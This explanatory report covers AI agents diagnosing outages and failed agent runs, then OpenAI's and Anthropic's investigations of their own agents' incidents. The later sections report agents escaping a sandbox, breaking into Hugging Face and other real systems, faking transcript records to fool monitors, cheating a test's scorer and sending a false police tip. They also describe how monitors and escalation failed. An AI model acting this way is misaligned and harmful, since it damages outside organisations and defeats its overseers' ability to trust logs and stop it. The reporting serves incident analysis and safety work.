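In the best results of 2026, AI systems named the faulty part of a broken service in almost nine cases out of ten. On a harder test, the best model found every cause in only a quarter of incidents. Much of the gap probably comes from how much information the system starts with and what counts as a correct answer. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models can diagnose other agents' failed runs, but these diagnoses are hard to score.

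### How an agent investigates an outage

A large online service consists of dozens or hundreds of small programs that call one another. These programs leave several kinds of evidence. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use or the share of requests that fail. Logs are messages that the programs write as they run. Request traces record the path of one customer's request from program to program. Engineers also keep a list of recent releases and settings changes.

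An AI agent searches this evidence in a loop. It proposes explanations, runs a query that could tell them apart, and uses the result to choose the next query. In the web shop, an agent called in at 14:29 might start with three hypotheses: the payment company is down, the database is overloaded, or a recent release broke the checkout. The request traces show customers waiting for a database connection before the shop contacts the payment company, so the payment company is probably not the cause. The database is handling less work than usual, so it isn't overloaded. The list of changes includes new settings at 14:02, four minutes before the first failures, and comparing the old and new settings files shows that the connection limit fell from 100 to 10. The low limit also explains the database's light load.

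Memory use also rose during the outage, but only because waiting requests piled up. An agent that stopped at the first unusual measurement might blame a memory shortage and recommend buying more memory. To avoid this mistake, it has to check that a suspected cause came before the failure and would explain the rest of the evidence.

Diagnosis needs to be fast because customers are waiting. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that intercepts an alarm before it reaches the on-call engineer and spends about two minutes running many queries in parallel. It then attaches its findings to the alarm, with links to the data. The system can only read data, so a wrong guess could mislead the engineer but couldn't break anything directly.

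### Early results

Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that looks for the code change behind an incident. Simple rules, such as checking who owns the affected code, narrow thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A small language model trained on Meta's past investigations then reads up to 20 changes at a time and picks the five most likely causes. It repeats this with the changes it picked until five remain. Meta tested the system on past incidents, using only the information available when each investigation began. The real cause was among the final five in 42 per cent of cases.

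That was much better than chance. If 300 changes were left after the first step, five random picks would include the right one less than 2 per cent of the time. But an engineer still had five changes to check, and more often than not none of them was the cause. Meta tried to limit the harm from wrong answers by withholding those in which the system had low confidence and making sure engineers could reproduce its results.

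Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) gave models a harder set of test problems, with 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and request traces. The best of the first entrants, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34 per cent. An answer scores only if every part of it is right, so an agent that found the faulty component but gave the wrong time would get no points. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard, which lists only one model, gives the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 34.9 per cent.

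The way the agent searched was part of the problem. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Nancy Leveson observed that human accident investigators similarly tend to stop at the first familiar event.

### The best results of 2026

Many research groups tried to improve on this by designing the investigation themselves, with fixed stages, written procedures or teams of specialised agents. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such designs help by comparing five published agents that use them with three simple set-ups on 90 failures from eight public datasets. In the first set-up, the model reads a prepared package of evidence and answers in a single call. In the second, it writes its own database queries.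 In the third, the coding agent Codex writes and runs its own analysis.

| Method | Cases in which the first answer was right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.5% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Published agents, average over three mid-priced models | 16–53% |
| Simple set-ups, average over the same three models | 65–77% |

The simple set-ups scored between 74 and 87 per cent with the three best-performing models. Longer reasoning changed the results by a few points at most but took up to seven times as long.

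In one case, customers of an online shop saw errors from the shopping cart, but the fault was in the inventory service, which had stopped accepting the cart's requests. The cart's log recorded 43 refused connections before the incident and 609 during it. A model given this log in a single call correctly identified the inventory service as the cause. One of the published agents reads logs only if the fixed procedure it has selected includes that step, so it can miss such evidence.

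The cases in this test were easier than many real outages. Bi and colleagues removed failures with several faults, and those for which neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence. They also told each system when the failure happened and which components to choose from. Nearly every case had one correct answer. On a test like this, an answer that blamed the AWS disruption of October 2025 on the DNS automation might get full marks without mentioning the lease collapse that prolonged the outage.

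Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses stricter scoring on 59 incidents. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming one real cause and one component that was not a cause halves the score. The best model scored 47 per cent when the benchmark launched in May. According to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, the current leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 56.2 per cent. Longer investigations were not more accurate in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 per cent. Agents that investigated for longer tended to list symptoms as causes.

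The lowest scores come from a test that starts with a complaint, as many real incidents do. In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues gave five leading models the records and source code of an online shop made up of 19 programs. The 1,079 tasks include some in which nothing is wrong. On tasks of medium difficulty, the best model found every cause in 25.3 per cent of incidents. When the report was little more than "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10 per cent. Without the source code, the models' scores fell by between 9 and 16 percentage points.

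| Test | What the AI system starts with | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | The time of the fault and a list of components | Naming a faulty component first | 87% |
| ITBench-AA | Alarms, logs and a map of the system | Naming every cause, with marks off for extras | 56.2% |
| ORCA-Bench, medium difficulty | A user's report, live records and source code | Naming every cause | 25.3% |
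| ORCA-Bench, hardest tasks | The same, but with a vague report | Naming every cause | 10% |

The tests used different models, so the table can't show exactly how much each difference matters. Traversal, the company behind ORCA-Bench, argues that progress requires purpose-built systems as well as better models. It sells an AI system for diagnosing outages, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Bi and colleagues found that general-purpose set-ups beat the specialised agents they tested, but they did not test Traversal's product.

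### Right answers with weak evidence

An agent that is right 87 per cent of the time is wrong in about one case in eight. The on-call engineer doesn't know which cases those are, so they need to be able to check the agent's reasoning. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs and found that agents had more trouble explaining how a fault spread than where it started. They cite a similar result from a newer version of OpenRCA, in which agents named a correct service 76.0 per cent of the time but followed a verified path from it to the symptoms only 61.5 per cent of the time.

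The unsuccessful agents could often have found the answer. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service around step 40 but never looked at its metrics. It then returned to the service where the symptom had appeared and blamed that instead. Other agents investigated unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. Lu and colleagues built two checks against such mistakes, one to tie the agent's claims to evidence and one to verify its conclusions. With these checks, the share of correct first answers rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark.

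### What companies report from real incidents

Google tested a diagnostic tool on live incidents in a controlled comparison. The tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it reduced the average time to mitigation by 10 per cent, which in the web shop would save about two of the 24 minutes between declaring the incident and ending it. A Google dashboard that automatically gathers the relevant evidence is associated with a reduction of about 44 per cent, but only for the incidents it supports. Google has an interest in good results because it builds these tools and sells AI models, but 10 per cent is a modest and believable figure.

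*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how an AI agent investigated an incident at Amazon. Somarouthu's team runs the servers behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling halfway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. It had narrowed the possible causes to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

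The agent was particularly useful for combining records. In an earlier incident, one model seemed to have run short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 per cent of the errors came from two groups of servers. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not in the middle of a weekend night.

Reading makes up 96.9 per cent of the Kiro agent's tool calls. The rest do other things, such as posting to a ticket, and the team can restrict them. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates. For difficult judgements, it asks models from three companies and looks for more evidence if they disagree. These are sensible precautions, but one successful night doesn't show how often the agent is right. The team also has a product to promote, since its agent runs on the same version of Kiro that Amazon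 offers to customers.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about using AI models on incidents at Anthropic, the reliability engineer Alex Palcuie (2026) gives a more mixed verdict. Palcuie considers the models superhuman at reading logs and request traces, but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. For example, a model might notice that memory use rose during the shop's outage and mistake this consequence for the cause. Palcuie concludes that AI can't yet replace human judgement in incident response. This conclusion is credible partly because Anthropic would benefit from the opposite one. It also agrees with the results of ORCA-Bench, where models often identified the most visible symptom as the cause.

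Reconstructing events suits these strengths better. After an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect.

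Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials on the company's own machines. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. The company has a stake in open models, but the advice is sound, because a team without one might find out during an emergency that safety filters block its requests.

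### Finding the mistake in an agent's run

Failure attribution means finding where an AI agent went wrong when it failed at a task. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people had marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. A model reads the record of a run and tries to identify both. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods found the marked step in 25.5 per cent of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent in the other. The best published score on the easier part has since risen to about 52 per cent. In *CatchBench* (2026), which also compares models' answers with labels, GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45 per cent of failed runs.

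These scores are hard to interpret because the labels can follow a simple pattern. Naagarajan and Streif ran agents on simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time.

This is because most of these agents failed by giving up. An agent that issues a wrong refund makes an identifiable mistake, but one that stops early could still have completed the task until it stopped. No single step ruined the run, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66, or 11.1 per cent, had a step after which success was impossible. On such failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

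They recommend subtracting the score of the best simple rule from the score of the method:

Lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position

On one set of airline runs, a method that used the agent's internal activity found the labelled step 53 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for the last-step rule. Its lift was −35 points, so it did worse than a rule that ignores the run's contents. The best published method on the easier part of Who&When has a lift of about +36 points, because the best simple rule there scores only 16 per cent. The last-step rule scores 12 per cent on the other part. The flaw is therefore severe in some benchmarks but doesn't make every result meaningless.

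Other benchmarks reveal the answer in different ways. Some researchers create failures by inserting an error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one such benchmark, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore gives the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time.

Even careful labels can be disputed after such patterns are removed, because many runs contain more than one error. In TRAIL, another collection of agents' runs, 81.1 per cent of the records do. Choosing one error as "the" mistake is as debatable as choosing one root cause for a cloud outage.

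### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A more direct test is to make the proposed correction and see whether the agent then succeeds. This is the counterfactual test used on the AWS disruption, but carried out as an experiment. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns this test into a benchmark. Its agents work for a simulated online retailer, where they read company policies, look up orders, issue refunds and write to customers. A program then checks the result exactly, including every refund to the cent.

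The model making the diagnosis sees the complete record of a failed run and knows that it failed, but not why. It chooses one step and one replacement action. The test then has four stages:

1. Restore the simulated company to its state just before the chosen step, by repeating all the earlier actions and confirming that each gives the same result as before.
2. Carry out the replacement action instead of the original one.
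3. Let the same agent continue on its own, five separate times, and count how often it succeeds.
4. Go back to the same point, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times.

The last stage is a placebo. Agents behave partly at random, so one that failed the first time may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis subtract these successes and call the result causal repair:

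Causal repair = (1/k) × Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Y(t, a)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and a is the original one. Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k, the number of continuations, is five. The result ranges from −1 to +1, and Canale and Soulis multiply it by 100 to get points.

In one of the tasks, a customer is owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy, ignore an outdated one, work out the refunds, issue them and email the customer. In the failed run, it got the refunds right, but its email at step 43 was missing something the checker required. The 13 models proposed several corrections:

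| Models | Step | Replacement action | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
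| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

For Grok 4.7, the calculation is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a correct refund into a wrong one, so the agent could no longer succeed. By comparison, in the placebo the agent repeated its original refund at step 42, still had to write the email, and succeeded in three of five attempts.

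Three models chose step 34, which came before the agent's visible mistake, and the correction two of them proposed also worked more than half the time. A benchmark with only one labelled step would have counted either step 34 or step 43 as a wrong answer.

### What the replays found

Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that the agents repeated consistently. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. The best models could therefore repair roughly half of these failures with a single action. The placebo, which restarted at a random step and repeated the original action, led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Without it, a useless diagnosis could have earned more than half as much credit as a good one.

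The ranking of the models means very little. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and about four of those would differ at the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, no two models differed significantly. They estimate that they would need about 84 failures to reliably detect a gap of 10 points. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. When Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at that setting, its score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

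Agreement with other models was a poor predictor of causal repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models preferred on 87 per cent of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. Always choosing the last step also worked badly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step but only +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

A single diagnosis is also less reliable than a model's average suggests. When GPT-6 Luna examined the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time, and its score on each failure changed by an average of 21 points. A team investigating one incident should probably ask for several diagnoses and test each one.

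### Explaining a failure and preventing it

A model that can explain a failed run might also be useful as a live supervisor. Canale and Soulis tested this by showing models the same runs step by step. Before each action that the agent couldn't take back, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once and didn't know how the run would end. The 62 failures were mixed with 25 runs that were heading for success, so that needless interventions would show up. Four models did both jobs:

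| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair during the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only Sol's fall of nearly 15 points was statistically significant. Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 that would have succeeded, but it tended to act too early. In four out of ten failing runs, it intervened before the step it identified as the cause when given the whole run. About 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order, compared with less than half for the other supervisors. The agent could read the right document and still make its mistake later.

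DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well as the best supervisor, at +43.5 on the failing runs. However, it wrote more than eight times as much text per decision as Sol, and a supervisor has to decide before every irreversible action. A company choosing a supervisor should test it on live decisions instead of relying on how well it explains old failures.

### How far the replay results apply

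All 62 failed runs came from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, it failed consistently on only three, and even those failures often disappeared on replay. A strong agent's rare mistakes may be harder to diagnose, and this method can't easily test them because the placebo would often succeed too.

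The tasks were also simulated, which made exact replay possible. In a real company, nobody can unsend an email, and the state of other companies' systems may be impossible to restore. A software team could still replay an agent's run if it had saved a copy of its database before the mistake.

Allowing only one replacement action makes the score easy to interpret but rules out some repairs. Five of the 62 failures could not be fixed by any model. Failures with three or more kinds of error had an average causal repair of +13.4 points, compared with +73.5 for runs that lacked only a refund and a correct email. A diagnosis that correctly listed three separate mistakes could still score zero, because correcting one would leave the other two.

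Causal repair also measures whether a correction works, which doesn't show why the agent failed. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run and earn the same score. But correcting the refund would help only that customer, while learning why the agent skipped the policy might let a developer prevent the same mistake with other customers.

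## How have AI companies investigated incidents caused by their own agents?

In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired a server that its agents had broken into, but didn't work out why they had done it. Within a week, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, which then used AI models to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI later published a detailed account and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four break-ins by Claude models.

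### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out the safeguards it applies to its customers' models. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI that was connected to the internet.

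Agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, then found a way to reach the internet through it. They collected Hugging Face access keys that other people had exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

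The agents did all of this to cheat on the test. Most had already worked out their flags from public code, but some had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, and they told the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

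### Six weeks of warnings

The first message, on 12 May, asked whether any other agent had a missing file. OpenAI had several chances to act between then and the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
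| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the research network | Responders traced an alarm to ExploitGym agents and their message board; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and closed the weakness behind it |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed the evaluations |
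| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led staff to stop the evaluations, and a day later they linked the agents to Hugging Face |

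The team made its observation in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Roughly the same interval separated the United crew's near miss in 1974 from the TWA crash. In both cases, the people who most needed the warning didn't get it. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that when Artifactory failed a week later, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of the response. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach them.

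It doesn't explain the advice of 27 June either. In a blameless review, investigators would ask why carrying on seemed reasonable. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job, and the staff may have thought the sandbox would contain it. They may also have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The article it published on the same day uses "should" instead of "could", and lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings among the factors that contributed to the incident. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the earlier events.

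### Why the July repair failed

Judged as ordinary incident response, the work on 5 and 6 July was quick and competent. Responders took the damaged server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed a password that many agents shared, blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents were online again, having found a separate weakness that nobody had known about.

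The repair had closed one route and left the agents' reasons for looking for another. Many of the tasks were still impossible or close to it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

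(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models had already solved some of these tasks in unintended ways, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected.

The model was also unchanged, because rebuilding a server deletes the agents' messages but does not affect behavior the model learned in training. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, partly during the weeks when the first message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned rewards. In one case, an agent that had to recreate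 a software library without seeing the original broke into where it was stored, copied it and received full credit.

Finally, all the sandboxes still shared one package store, and the permission an agent needed to install software also let it leave a message there.

Google's speaker team made a similar mistake in 2017, when it resumed a release after a mitigation had stopped the symptoms. Before restarting on 7 July, OpenAI could have given a few closely supervised agents unsolvable tasks in the rebuilt environment to see what they tried. It could also have set aside the 198 unsolved tasks. This would have made the test a less complete measure of the model's abilities, which requires tasks that no earlier model could do, but it would have removed the main subject of the agents' discussions.

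### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report confirms the other.

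| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Time | About five weeks from discovery to publication | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Evidence | Company logs, and automated reviews of millions of runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Missed warnings | Listed, but largely unexplained | Out of scope |
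| Corrective plan | Described | Out of scope |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined. A few agents coordinated the rest by handing out assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others.

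Someone who examined one agent's run in isolation could easily miss the influence of the others. OpenAI gives an example in which an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In the three-factor framework, one agent's bad decision had become part of another's context. Some agents, however, called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

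METR and OpenAI differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent another incident, while giving agents an accepted way to report an impossible task might do more.

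OpenAI and METR also differ on whether the records are reliable. To hide their cheating from the scorer, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its collection, in which an agent had successfully faked part of the record. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the ones it gave METR. All the faked entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's trace with records the agent can't reach, such as network logs.

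The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data while drawing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. The researchers caught these errors and expect they missed others. Their main counts are probably about right because they could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' goals deserves more caution.

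### OpenAI's corrective plan

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. The changes to incident response are the ones most relevant to the missed warnings, and the decision of 27 June is a useful test of them:

| Change | How it should work | Would it have stopped the run on 27 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers, in development | Define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents | Only if the message board counted as severe |
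| 30-minute rule | After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Probably, because the alert was genuine |
| Automatic termination, planned | Software ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert | No, because staff did respond |
| Decision rights | Specify who can stop a run, isolate systems or approve a restart | Unclear, but it might have delayed the restart on 7 July |

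The 30-minute rule is the best of these because it requires somebody to show that an alert is false, whereas in June somebody had to make the case for stopping. Saying "this is only a hacking test" would not be enough. But the rule currently applies to OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning, and the June alarm came from a security tool. OpenAI says that its wider escalation protocol will cover warnings from other systems and from employees. That protocol needs to be as strict, or somebody could again have to make the case for stopping when the next warning comes.

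The general case for stopping agents automatically depends on how quickly they can cause harm compared with how quickly people can respond. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and pausing the agents could then take another 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from its servers. It took them about another 11 hours to run their own code on those servers. A one-hour response would have been too late to stop the first leak but early enough to prevent most of the damage.

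OpenAI promises to clarify who approves restoration. This could help, but OpenAI doesn't say what the approver must check. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July apparently didn't know that agents had been coordinating for weeks, so naming an approver would not have been enough. The approver would also need a list of all earlier alerts about the same system, with an explanation of how the repair dealt with each one.

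OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and is placing risky code behind two independent layers of network isolation. These are strong remedies because they don't depend on an agent's good behaviour or on anyone's memory. The company is also training models to recognise a broken task and either ask for help or stop, but it has not yet reported how well this works. It found that its production instructions and tools could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, though it describes this comparison as preliminary in the technical report.

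OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a good check against the original failure, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour, and a different incident may be harder to recognise.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set of runs that this review had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as severe.

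Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, explains what went wrong in four incidents during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target.

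In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its reasoning, Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

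The new diagnosis is based mainly on reruns, in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear limits in the instructions might therefore be enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 also needed different training or a barrier it couldn't cross.

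In the third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. A reviewer with only the original transcript would probably have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

Anthropic could not find a definitive root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but, unlike the probing that OpenAI found, didn't become more common as they progressed. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still far too often for a model with a live connection.

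Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the incidents. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. This failure is relevant to OpenAI because its 30-minute rule depends on monitors that read reasoning, although they also examine actions.

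Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the main changes. The company briefly paused its own hacking evaluations and moved the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes. A new classifier blocks any escape attempt it detects, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must now check before every evaluation that internet access is blocked, and should confirm that each task has a solution. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

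The same article describes a mistake that resembles OpenAI's in June. Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged some training environments as faulty, for example because a model could cheat in them. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which is a more direct remedy than adding another monitor.

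### Smaller incidents and near misses

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of its tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

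On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. The model was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators.

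| | Break-ins, reported in September | Website actions, reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Causes named | An open connection, biased reasoning and recklessness | For the police tip, instructions that left out forms |
| Delay | About seven months for the oldest case | About two months for the tip |
| Main change | Stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks actions | No live internet in internal evaluations until monitoring proves reliable |

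A longer list of forbidden actions would have prevented the tip, but not other actions that nobody thought to list. Turning off internet access is a stronger remedy, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing how Claude behaves on real websites. Police called the delay unacceptable. The criticism is fair, since police could have wasted time on the tip, and a company that runs agents on other people's websites can't rely on recipients to catch its agents' mistakes.

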